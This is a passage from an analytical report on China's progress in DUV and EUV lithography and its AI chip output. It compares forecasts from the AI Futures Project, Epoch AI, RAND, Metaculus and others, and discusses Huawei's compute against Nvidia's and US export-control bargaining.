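Technical difficulty probably explains only part of those 30 years. Chipmakers had no use for a 7 nm-capable scanner in 2004, so each new model only had to serve the next node or two. A country that aims straight for 7 nm could skip some of the intermediate models.

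EUV arrived much later than its developers had planned. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a history from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), dates the industry's concerted effort to 1997, when Intel led the formation of a consortium, EUV LLC. The consortium committed $250 million to American national laboratories and wanted a factory-ready machine by 2004. EUV LLC had one prototype by then and dissolved.

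ASML put a small team to work on its own EUV prototype in 2001. In 2006 it shipped demonstration machines to imec and to a college in New York State, and in 2008 the college used its machine to make the first EUV test chips. ASML shipped a preproduction system in 2010 and a production system in 2013, but Samsung and TSMC did not sell products made with EUV until 2019. TSMC's 5 nm process followed in 2020.

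ASML also came close to running out of money. Suppliers had priced EUV machines at $15–20 million in 2001, but by 2010 they cost $120 million. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion to keep ASML's work going.

Some of the delay occurred because engineers kept finding ways to extend DUV, which made EUV less urgent. The technical problems were also severe. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, the optics, the masks and the vacuum environment each took about ten years to approach production readiness.

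### The forecast's arithmetic

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate used ASML's history to forecast when China will reach two milestones. The first is large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips with home-built immersion scanners, and the second is the same for 5 nm chips with home-built EUV scanners. A machine that only produces light or a few working chips does not meet either milestone.

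The forecasts use two methods. The industry-level method measures how long the global industry took to mature and adds that time to the year China's industry started. The product-level method matches China's best machine to an ASML machine from a certain year, then adds the time ASML took to get from that machine to the one being forecast.

| Machine and method | Period in ASML's or the industry's history | Years | Chinese starting point | Result |
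|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry-level | First DUV research scanner (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm (2018) | 30 | SMEE opens, 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV, industry-level | ASML's first DUV scanner (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first 248 nm scanner, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, product-level | ASML's 2007 scanners to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | 8 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| DUV, product-level | ASML's 2007 scanners to TSMC's 7 nm (2018) | 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
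| EUV, industry-level | EUV LLC (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | 23 | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, industry-level | EUV LLC (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | 23 | Huawei takes a central role, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product-level | Demonstration machine of 2008 to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | 12 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, product-level | Demonstration machine of 2006 to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | 14 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

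The ranges are therefore 2032–2038 for DUV and 2037–2044 for EUV. The AI Futures Project treats the midpoints as medians, which puts DUV around 2035 and EUV between 2038 and 2041. It says any forecast that puts either milestone in the 2020s needs strong justification.

The industry-level results depend on debatable starting dates, and moving a starting date by five years moves the result by the same amount. SMEE's 248 nm scanner brought in about $50 million before the company dropped it for lack of interest, and a different company now makes China's immersion scanner. The 2015 date for EUV is the year of a policy document. According to a Hoover Institution chapter, the document set a goal for Chinese firms to reach the top international grade in lithography, including EUV, by 2030.

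So far, China does not seem to have advanced faster than ASML did, judging by two rough comparisons. ASML took 13 years to go from its first 248 nm scanner to its first immersion scanner. China took about 14, from SMEE's machine in 2011 to the immersion trials of 2025. Counting from SMEE's founding, China took 23 years, compared with 16 for the global industry.

Matching the Shenzhen EUV prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 looks generous to China, because ASML's machines went to outside laboratories, whereas the Shenzhen prototype has apparently stayed where its engineers built it. The consortium's prototype, finished by 2004, may be a closer match. On that comparison, counting 16 years from the Shenzhen prototype gives 2041. Counting from the first chips gives a similar date. ASML's customers needed 12 years to get from test chips to 5 nm production, and people close to the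 Shenzhen project expect working chips in 2030, which would put 5 nm production in 2042.

All of these dates are based on one success, ASML's, so the published ranges understate the uncertainty. If China moved twice as fast as ASML from its 2025 prototype, it would reach the EUV milestone in 2031 or 2032. If it took 50% longer than ASML, it would get there between 2043 and 2046. China might also fail, as Canon and Nikon did despite having far more experience building scanners.

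### Whether a follower would be faster

To mass-produce 5 nm chips with its own EUV machines by 2030, China would have to do in five years what took ASML 12 to 14. It has advantages that ASML lacked, including knowing what works. For example, ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin, and China can start with tin.

Chinese projects also hire people who have done the work before. In a 2021 CSET survey, seven industry experts rated skilled staff as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines combined. People on the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. Hacking is another route to ASML's knowledge, and Chinese hackers have broken into the company several times.

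Lack of money is unlikely to hold China back. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) puts ASML's spending on EUV research at more than €6 billion over 17 years. China's Big Fund III is several times that amount, though it has to cover the whole chip industry. Chinese suppliers can also rely on the state to pay, whereas ASML's suppliers needed a business case before they invested.

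Taking an EUV machine apart would probably help China less than people fear. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected an EUV scanner had reached China. ASML denied it, and no evidence has become public. Documents list 314 ASML EUV machines running and 26 retired worldwide, none of them in mainland China, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). Gilli, Gilli and colleagues argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (2026) that a captured machine would reveal design choices and speed up work on individual parts, but would not give engineers the experience of keeping the machine running or of making thousands of processes work together within tolerances often smaller than an atom.

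China's suppliers are less experienced than ASML's were. ASML makes only about 15% of an EUV machine itself, and its suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf led the world in optics and lasers before EUV development began. Many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university research, and a delay in one essential part holds up the whole machine.

China also has weaker factories in which to test its machines. ASML tuned its machines in the factories of TSMC, Samsung and Intel. SMIC is much smaller than TSMC and has lower yields, which leave fewer good wafers for testing and make it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a fault. Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic scanners when they could buy ASML's. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no manufacturer had dared to switch on a domestic scanner in its factory.

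AI tools are the hardest factor to judge. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which AI agents can already help write. Better simulations could replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could speed up others. But learning whether a mirror survives a year of tin debris takes about a year, unless engineers find a reliable way to age it faster.

ASML and its partners took 11 years to get from forming the consortium to making the first test chips, and another 11 to get from test chips to products. Published research, former ASML staff and salvaged parts save a follower the most time before the first test chips. After that, progress depends more on reliable suppliers and practice in good factories, where China is behind. A follower could plausibly save several years overall, but seems unlikely to cut the total by more than half without a large contribution from AI.

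### What the July 2026 reports change

A month after the forecast, news broke that a Chinese company was producing immersion scanners, and ASML's shares fell more than 7%. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as refuting the AI Futures Project.

The reports describe 28 nm-class Chinese machines that are still in validation, while the forecast is about making 7 nm chips at commercial scale. The forecast's product-level method already started from a Chinese prototype in 2025, and the AI Futures Project noted that the prototype's maker was aiming for mass production in 2027. It expected the scanner to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, which it dates to 2009. If the scanners of 2026 correspond to ASML's position in 2009, adding the six to nine years that remained gives 2032–2035, one year earlier than before.

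The news does weaken the forecast on one point, the willingness of Chinese chipmakers to use domestic scanners. The AI Futures Project itself named adoption by factories as one of the most valuable signals to watch. If SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT keep running these scanners on real wafers, the scanners' makers will get the practice that SMEE never had.

The 7 nm milestone is also a poor guide to when China will first get relief from the export controls, because home-built scanners could take over SMIC's easier layers several years before they can print the finest ones.

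Prominent Chinese academics and industry executives have suggested that China aim for stable 14 nm production and trial operation of an all-domestic 7 nm line by 2030. That target fits the forecast, since commercial 7 nm production would then follow in the early 2030s. The forecast would be clearly wrong if SMIC printed the finest layers of 7 nm chips in volume on Chinese-made scanners before 2032.

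### Experts, crowds and company chiefs

Other predictions range from 2030 to after 2040, partly because they define success differently. In a 2021 survey, CSET asked when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, which is too vague to compare with a date for a particular machine. A July 2025 CSET report found that China had advanced little in lithography over the previous five years, according to *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* (Fang, 2025).

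RAND, an American policy research organisation, collected probabilities from analysts, specialists and members of the public on its crowd forecasting platform until the end of November 2024. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), the crowd gave a 37% chance that a Chinese organisation would produce an immersion scanner capable of at least 140 wafers an hour before 2026, not counting prototypes. No qualifying machine had appeared by the deadline. This single result is weak evidence about the crowd's skill, because an event with a 37% chance should usually not happen.

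The same crowd gave a 45% chance of a Chinese EUV scanner capable of 90 wafers an hour before 2030. At the ratio of EUV power to wafers per hour that ASML reported in 2018, such a machine needs about 180 watts of EUV light, while Langdao's source produces 15 watts. The forecast also predates news of the Shenzhen prototype, but 45% still looks too high with three years left.

RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared the crowd with a panel that used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasoning. Both groups named similar factors, and the expert panel was slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). The accuracy comparison can only apply to the 2026 deadline, because the 2030 question is still open, so it is weak evidence for preferring experts.

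Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus are far more optimistic about China. On the question *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV*, 51 forecasters together gave an 87% chance of this happening before 2033. The title doesn't specify a Chinese-made machine, so smuggled scanners or a relaxation of the controls might also count. Forecasters on a related question gave a 90% chance that a Chinese company would market an EUV machine by 2033, but a company can market a machine years before factories rely on it. These differences in wording don't fully explain the gap between an 87% chance before 2033 and an earliest date of 2037.

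TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS analysts expect Chinese immersion scanners in high-volume production within two to five years and consider EUV unlikely within ten. They cite a surge in Chinese patents on light sources and lasers. One of the analysts, Francois-Xavier Bouvignies, places China "at a similar stage to ASML in 2004" in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. If China took as long as ASML did from that stage, it would reach 7 nm with DUV in 2040 and 5 nm with EUV in 2042, later than most of the AI Futures Project's dates.

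Company executives give rounder numbers and have interests at stake. In 2024, ASML's chief executive said China was 10 to 15 years behind, as Shilov reports in *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet gave the same figure in November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026). If the figure were a forecast of when China will catch up, it would imply that China had made no progress in two years, so it is more likely a loose description of the technology gap. Fouquet also argues that selling China older scanners preserves the gap, a policy that would benefit ASML.

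Frank Rohmund, who runs the chip division of ASML's optics supplier Zeiss, called 15 years a "reasonable" estimate for Chinese EUV but said progress there was hard to measure, according to 권 (2026), *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과*. Zeiss opposes tighter controls. Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects China to have its own advanced lithography tools by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, so it benefits if people think controls are futile.

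| Who and when | Prediction | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd, November 2024 | 37% before 2026 | Immersion scanner capable of 140 wafers an hour |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd, November 2024 | 45% before 2030 | EUV scanner capable of 90 wafers an hour |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | By 2030 | Fully domestic DUV scanners; EUV still "pre-commercial" |
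| Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, April 2026 | EUV unlikely before 2036 | System for high-volume manufacturing |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | DUV 2032–2038, EUV 2037–2044 | Large-scale commercial use at 7 nm and 5 nm |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | 87% before 2033 | Chinese factory uses EUV in volume |
| UBS, September 2026 | DUV 2028–2031, EUV unlikely before 2036 | High-volume production of scanners |
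| Frank Rohmund of Zeiss, September 2026 | About 2041 | China develops its own EUV machine |
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia, 2026 | By 2030 | "Advanced lithography", undefined |
| Christophe Fouquet of ASML, November 2026 | 10–15 years behind | Undefined |

Several of these predictions are compatible. Patel's forecast of "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030 easily fits a 2037 milestone, since ASML's machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) reports that Ahn also allows for a one-off Chinese demonstration. Most specialists expect Chinese immersion scanners in some quantity by about 2030 and EUV in volume after 2035. The two crowds and Huang are the main dissenters on EUV.

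### Before and after the commercial milestone

A state that doesn't need a profit could use EUV machines before they are commercially viable. ASML shipped its first production system in 2013, five to seven years after its demonstration machines. The same interval starting in 2025 would put a Chinese equivalent in 2030–2032, or in 2034 if the Shenzhen prototype is closer to the consortium's 2004 machine.

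A small number of machines could matter because Huawei makes few AI chips by world standards. An EUV scanner that exposes 1,900 wafers a day, roughly what ASML's installed machines averaged around 2020, could print all 14 EUV layers of a 5 nm-class process on about 4,000 wafers a month. Huawei needs fewer wafers than that to meet its 2026 target for the Ascend 950PR on SMIC's current process. Early Chinese machines would be slower and break down more often, so Huawei would need several of them, and its chips would be expensive.

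Matching the rest of the world's output would take much longer. ASML delivered 44 EUV scanners in 2025. It expected to deliver about 65 in 2026 and plans to deliver more than 80 in 2027. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese chipmakers could eventually want more than 100 a year. ASML needed seven years after the first EUV products to reach 65 a year, so a Chinese maker that passed the commercial milestone in 2038 and grew at the same pace would reach 65 a year in 2045.

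## Forecasts of China's AI compute to 2030

China will probably not run its own EUV scanners in volume before the late 2030s, so its AI compute until 2030 depends on imported immersion scanners, SMIC's current processes and the memory Huawei can get. In a 2026 forecast comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's, Epoch AI treats high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the limit through 2028 and assumes that SMIC can supply enough logic dies to match the available HBM.

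### From gigabytes to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates how much HBM Huawei receives in a year, divides that by the memory in each chip to get the number of chips, and uses each chip's speed to convert the total to H100-equivalents. The memory estimate starts from CXMT's planned ramp, described earlier. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. It assumes Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in each of the next two years.

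Chinese HBM for 2026 comes to 23 million GB, enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 GB each. Together they provide 120,000 H100-equivalents of compute. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips provide 23 million H100-equivalents, about 190 times as much.

Huawei does much better than that in practice, because it also has stockpiled foreign HBM, smuggled HBM and the slower memory in the 950PR. With all of these sources included, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips, or 0.88 million H100-equivalents. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, and at most 6% anywhere in Epoch AI's uncertainty range. About 44% of Huawei's compute comes from chips with foreign memory.

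China's stockpile of foreign HBM runs out in 2026. Epoch AI expects China to produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. This forecast is somewhat too low for what China can make by itself, because it leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese too. With the 950PR included, chips with Chinese memory already provide 0.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 2% of Nvidia's total.

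H100-equivalents also overstate Huawei's performance. The 910C's rated speed is 81% of an H100's, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs about 60% as well. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. Measured by bandwidth, its domestic production rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

### Memory and compute per gigabyte

When memory is the limit, a company's compute is its usable memory multiplied by the compute it pairs with each gigabyte. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei's domestic output in the same way:

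| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in compute per GB | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's lead in total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Nvidia's main chips in 2026 carry 288 GB of memory each, so 5.9 million of them hold about 1.7 billion GB, or 73 times Huawei's 23 million GB.

The lead over China in memory shrinks as CXMT grows, while the lead in compute per gigabyte widens as Nvidia moves to its Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI expects Rubin Ultra to perform 38 quadrillion four-bit operations per second (38 petaflops) with 256 GB of memory. Huawei's Ascend 960 performs 4 petaflops with 288 GB, according to a table in Tom's Hardware. Rubin Ultra would therefore have nearly 11 times as much compute per gigabyte as the Ascend 960. The ratio for Nvidia's whole range is lower because Nvidia also sells older chips.

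Some of that lead comes from Nvidia's design choices. Early reports put Rubin Ultra's memory at 1,000 GB, which would give it only 2.7 times the 960's compute per gigabyte. Because memory is scarce, Nvidia is considering as little as 192 GB, which would raise the ratio to about 14.

Huawei could also use less memory per unit of compute if SMIC made more logic. At the yields estimated earlier, 1 million H100-equivalents take about 7,000 wafers a month, before packaging losses. Doubling the compute per gigabyte would take another 7,000 wafers a month, which SMIC could probably spare. Matching Nvidia's ratio would take more than 60,000, most of SMIC's projected advanced capacity for 2027. The arithmetic units in such a chip would also spend more time waiting for data, so its real performance would rise less than its rated performance.

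Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) reports that Huawei will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and a second version, the 960PR, in the third. Huawei had previously planned a single Ascend 960 for the end of 2027. Launching the 960DT early would reduce the total compute Huawei gets from a fixed supply of HBM. The 288 GB in one 960DT could supply three 950DTs, which together have 1.5 H100-equivalents, against 1.0 for the 960DT. The 960PR could add to the total if, like the 950PR, it uses memory that is easier to obtain.

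### The optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI also estimates a deliberately generous case for 2030. It assumes that Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with a guessed 384 GB of memory and 16 petaflops per chip. The result is 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

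In this case lithography becomes a limit again. A wafer of Ascend 950s provides about 13 H100-equivalents at the yields estimated earlier, and SMIC's projected N+4 process would raise that to about 15. Huawei would need 65,000 to 100,000 logic wafers a month, compared with the 80,000 that Patel and colleagues expect from all of SMIC's advanced lines in 2027. A process with an industry-standard defect rate would halve the number of wafers Huawei needs.

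The memory needs even more scanners. At the earlier guess of 20 immersion exposures per wafer, 2 million memory wafers a month would occupy about 300 immersion scanners, far more than the roughly 180 DUV scanners China imported from 2021 to 2024. The optimistic case therefore requires several more years of heavy imports, or Chinese immersion scanners good enough for memory by the end of the decade. If the MATCH Act stopped both sales and servicing, China could not reach 12 million H100-equivalents by 2030.

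### Rival forecasts and how they have fared

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, forecasts chip output directly. Its median case starts from the highest public estimate for 2025 and assumes output roughly doubles each year. Its high case doubles every number in the median case.

| Forecast | Huawei's AI chips, 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
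|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | – | – |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, on Chinese HBM alone | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |

The forecasts for 2026 differ mostly because they use different assumptions about memory. Patel and colleagues counted only Chinese HBM and ruled out chips with slower memory. McGuire's forecast has no explicit memory limit, so its median case reaches 1 million H100-equivalents in 2027, a year before Epoch AI's domestic baseline does. Epoch AI counted every source of memory for 2026 but only Chinese HBM for later years.

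The forecasts agree much more closely on Huawei's compute as a percentage of Nvidia's. McGuire's high case puts it at 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and the median case falls from just under 3% to 1% over the same period. Nvidia is growing so fast that doubling Huawei's output changes the figure by only a few percentage points.

There is no audited count of Huawei's chips, but its revenue gives a rough check on these forecasts. Huawei reportedly earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025. If it had sold only 200,000, they would have cost an average of $37,500 each, nearly three times the price of a 910C at the start of 2026. At the 910C's price, $7.5 billion buys about 560,000 chips, and more if many were cheaper 910Bs. The Commerce Department's estimate was therefore almost certainly too low, and 800,000 is plausible. If the revenue includes networking and whole systems, the number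 of chips is somewhat lower.

By the same check, 1.5 million chips looks high for 2026. Huawei expected revenue of $12 billion, which for 1.5 million chips is $8,000 each, but in September even its cheapest new chip, the 950PR, sold for about $11,900. At that price, Huawei would reach $12 billion by selling about 1 million chips. The number could be higher, because Huawei may have set its expectation before prices rose and large customers probably pay less. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. The total seems most likely to be between 1 million and 1.5 million.

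Other Chinese designers add a modest amount. Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, which McGuire calculates would provide 12% as much compute as Huawei's 2025 output in the high case. Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are also increasing production. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI compute at about 80%, which implies a national total of roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. These firms compete with Huawei for the same HBM, so their growth would mostly redistribute China's supply. In a comparison of the two countries, American designers other than Nvidia more than offset these Chinese firms, because McGuire estimates that Google's chips alone provided about a third as much compute as Nvidia's in 2025.

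### Stacking logic to get around the scanner

Huawei plans to make faster chips without EUV using LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face. Copper pads on the two surfaces join directly, without solder, so the connections can be very dense. Signals then take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the chip.

The first mass-produced logic-folding chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip, appeared on 7 September 2026, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026). A teardown described in Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* found most of the computing circuits on a die that SMIC apparently made with N+3. The caches are on a second die, apparently made with the older N+2. About 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals through the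 lower die and take up about 8% of its usable area.

Huawei claims that folding raises transistor density from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre, but the higher figure counts the transistors on both layers against the area of one. Each die measures about 121 mm², according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), so the chip uses 241 mm² of silicon, against about 140 mm² for its predecessor. By Huawei's density figures, it has about a third more transistors on 72% more silicon, so folding puts more transistors in each package but fewer on each wafer.

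The efficiency gain looks more solid. Huawei reports that the folded chip uses 41% less power for the same processor performance. Epoch AI notes that the folded chip ran at 0.9 volts and 2.5 GHz in that test, while the older one ran at 1.1 volts and 2.75 GHz. Power rises roughly with frequency and the square of voltage, so those settings alone would save about 39%. Folding helped by letting the chip do the same work at the lower settings. Huawei's 13% increase in clock speed came at the full 1.1 volts, so a user cannot have both gains at once. The research firm Bernstein estimates that the chip cut Huawei's lag behind Apple from about four years to three.

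Folding a data-centre chip is much harder than folding a phone chip. Epoch AI illustrates the yield problem by pairing dies at random, assuming the defect density estimated earlier for SMIC. About half of the pairs of phone dies work, but only about 1% of the pairs of 800 mm² dies do.

Whether Huawei can avoid this depends on how it bonds the dies. Bonding two whole wafers is quick, but a bad die can land on a good one. Cutting up one wafer first lets the factory test that wafer's dies and bond only the good ones. The table applies the earlier defect densities to a pair of wafers, without counting bonding failures.

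| Size of each die | Working stacks, untested dies, 0.26 flaws per cm² | Working stacks, tested dies, 0.26 flaws per cm² | Working stacks, untested dies, 0.077 flaws per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 mm² (Kirin 9050 Pro) | About 280 | About 380 | About 440 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 18 | 50 | 77 |
| 800 mm² | 1 | 8 | 19 |

Bonding untested wafers would therefore waste almost two-thirds of the good Ascend dies at SMIC's estimated defect density. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* (2026) quotes the Taiwanese professor B.W. Yang, who argues that Huawei chose whole-wafer bonding because export controls cover the machines for bonding separate dies. Epoch AI lists both kinds of machine as uncontrolled. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond separate dies, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45%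 in the fourth quarter, which favours Epoch AI's reading.

Heat is the other obstacle to stacking, because two layers of logic must shed their heat through one surface. A phone chip draws about 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds. Huawei plans to practise folding on several generations of phone chips before using it in the Ascend 990, around 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Nvidia's Feynman chip should stack logic in 2028, on a much denser process. By the standard measure, Ahmad and Wagner put Huawei's folded density at 215 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030, while Epoch AI expects more than 500 million for Feynman.

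### Three measures of the delay

"Years behind" can mean at least three things, and each has a different answer at the end of 2026.

At the same transistor density, SMIC is five to six and a half years behind TSMC, depending on whether it is compared with TSMC's N6 or N7+. The lag would grow to about eight years if SMIC does not match N5 until 2028.

Huawei is at least four years behind Nvidia in performance per chip, because its Ascend 950 is half as fast as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Huawei's first chip to match the H100 on paper is the 960DT, due in early 2027. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI therefore expects the lag to stay at three to four years through 2030.

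Huawei is about three years behind Nvidia in total output. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its 2025 production of 4 million to 5 million chips was double that of 2024. That implies about 2.25 million chips in 2024, mostly of the H100's generation, so Nvidia probably produced more in 2023 than Huawei's 2026 total of 0.88 million H100-equivalents.

The measures disagree mainly because the leaders improve at different speeds. A given gap converts into years as follows:

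years behind = ln(gap) ÷ ln(leader's yearly growth)

| Measure | Leader's advantage in 2026 | Leader's yearly growth | Years behind, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density (N3P against N+3) | 2 times | 16% | 4.6 |
| Performance per chip (Rubin against Ascend 950) | 17.5 times | 72% | 5.3 |
| Total yearly output (Nvidia against Huawei) | 26 times | 220% | 2.8 |

The growth rate for density is based on Nvidia's A100 in 2020 and Rubin in 2026, the rate for speed on the H100 in 2022 and Rubin, and the rate for output on Nvidia's output in 2024 and 2026. The formula assumes steady growth, so it only roughly matches the dates above. Still, a 26-fold gap in output is a shorter lag than a twofold gap in density, because Nvidia's output has roughly tripled each year and density takes almost five years to double.

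The gap in the per-chip row will soon narrow. Rubin runs at 35 petaflops and Huawei's 950 at 2, but the 960DT will run at 4, cutting the gap by half to about nine times. Epoch AI and McGuire both forecast a gap of about 17 times for 2027 because, when they made their forecasts, the 960 was not due until the end of that year.

China's lag in AI chip output will probably grow once its foreign stockpile is gone. Epoch AI's baseline for domestic production in 2028 is just under 1 million H100-equivalents, which matches Nvidia's output of about 2023, a lag of five years. In the optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would match Nvidia's output of 2025 or 2026, a lag of four to five years.

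If ASML could ship EUV scanners to SMIC tomorrow, SMIC would still need several years to develop a process around them. The largest gain would be in transistor density, where EUV could in principle close the whole twofold gap with TSMC's N3P.

Performance per chip would improve later and by less. Better yields would also let Huawei use dies of up to 800 mm², twice the size of the 950's. The denser process and larger dies could provide a factor of four out of the 17.5, equal to about two and a half years of improvement at Nvidia's rate. The rest comes from chip design, power and clock speed, which EUV affects only indirectly.

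Access to EUV would barely change total output at first, because it would not give Huawei more HBM, and SMIC can already make more logic than the memory supports. Relaxing the controls on HBM would do much more. Patel and colleagues thought 5 million 910Cs were possible in 2026 with enough HBM. Even half that number would provide 2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for the year. The lithography controls would matter more for total output by about 2030, if China's memory makers grow fast enough to need all the scanners and SMIC's logic runs short.

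### Imported, smuggled and rented compute

Forecasts of Huawei's output leave out the foreign chips that Chinese companies can use. The rules McGuire describes allow these companies to rent American AI chips through cloud services, and DeepSeek was still running most of its models on Western hardware in September 2025, according to Patel and colleagues.

Legal imports could be the largest source of compute. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory. McGuire considered a hypothetical case in which China buys 3 million H200s in 2026. McGuire did not expect China's own factories to produce that much compute in a year until 2028 or 2029. Under Epoch AI's baseline for domestic production, they would take even longer.

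The table shows how much foreign chips would add. All the quantities except McGuire's are round numbers chosen for comparison.

| Source | Chips | H100-equivalents | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported H200s, McGuire's case | 3 million | 3 million | 3.4 times |
| Imported H20s, a weaker version for China | 1 million | About 0.16 million | 18% |
| Smuggled H100s | 100,000 | 0.1 million | 11% |
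| Rented B300s | 100,000 | 0.34 million | 39% |

Renting a fairly small number of Nvidia's current chips, perhaps from a single foreign data centre, would thus raise China's usable compute by a large fraction. The 35,000 GB300 chips that the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had about half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made that year, even by McGuire's high-end assumptions about Huawei's output.

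Before the controls, China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue. If Chinese buyers took the same share of Nvidia's compute in 2026, they would receive 4.6 million to 5.8 million H100-equivalents, 5 to 6.5 times Huawei's output. Revenue and compute shares may differ, but this range is a reasonable estimate of what China could have bought in an open market.

A state can depend on some of these sources more than others. Imported and smuggled chips keep working inside China for years after a ban, so temporarily relaxing the rules adds lasting compute. A foreign provider can cut off access to rented chips within a day, and the user's data and models may be on servers under another government's control. Rented compute can help Chinese companies train and serve commercial models, but a military or intelligence service would have good reasons to avoid it.

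## What the leverage has bought so far

When China is short of compute, Washington can offer to relax the controls in return for something it wants from Beijing, or it can keep them and hope that the shortage holds Chinese AI back. In 2025 and 2026 it tried both, sometimes in the same week.

### Chip-design software for rare earths

The clearest bargain involved electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to lay out and check circuits with billions of transistors. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens of Germany together hold more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

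In April 2025 China answered new American tariffs by requiring licences to export several rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors, cars and weapons. The two sides agreed a truce in Geneva in May, but Chinese approvals still came slowly. Washington retaliated by cutting off China's access to chip-design software, according to a CNN story carried by KVIA. Siemens received a letter about the restriction on 23 May (Hemmelgarn, 2025). Synopsys received one on 29 May and suspended its financial guidance the same day (Synopsys, 2025).

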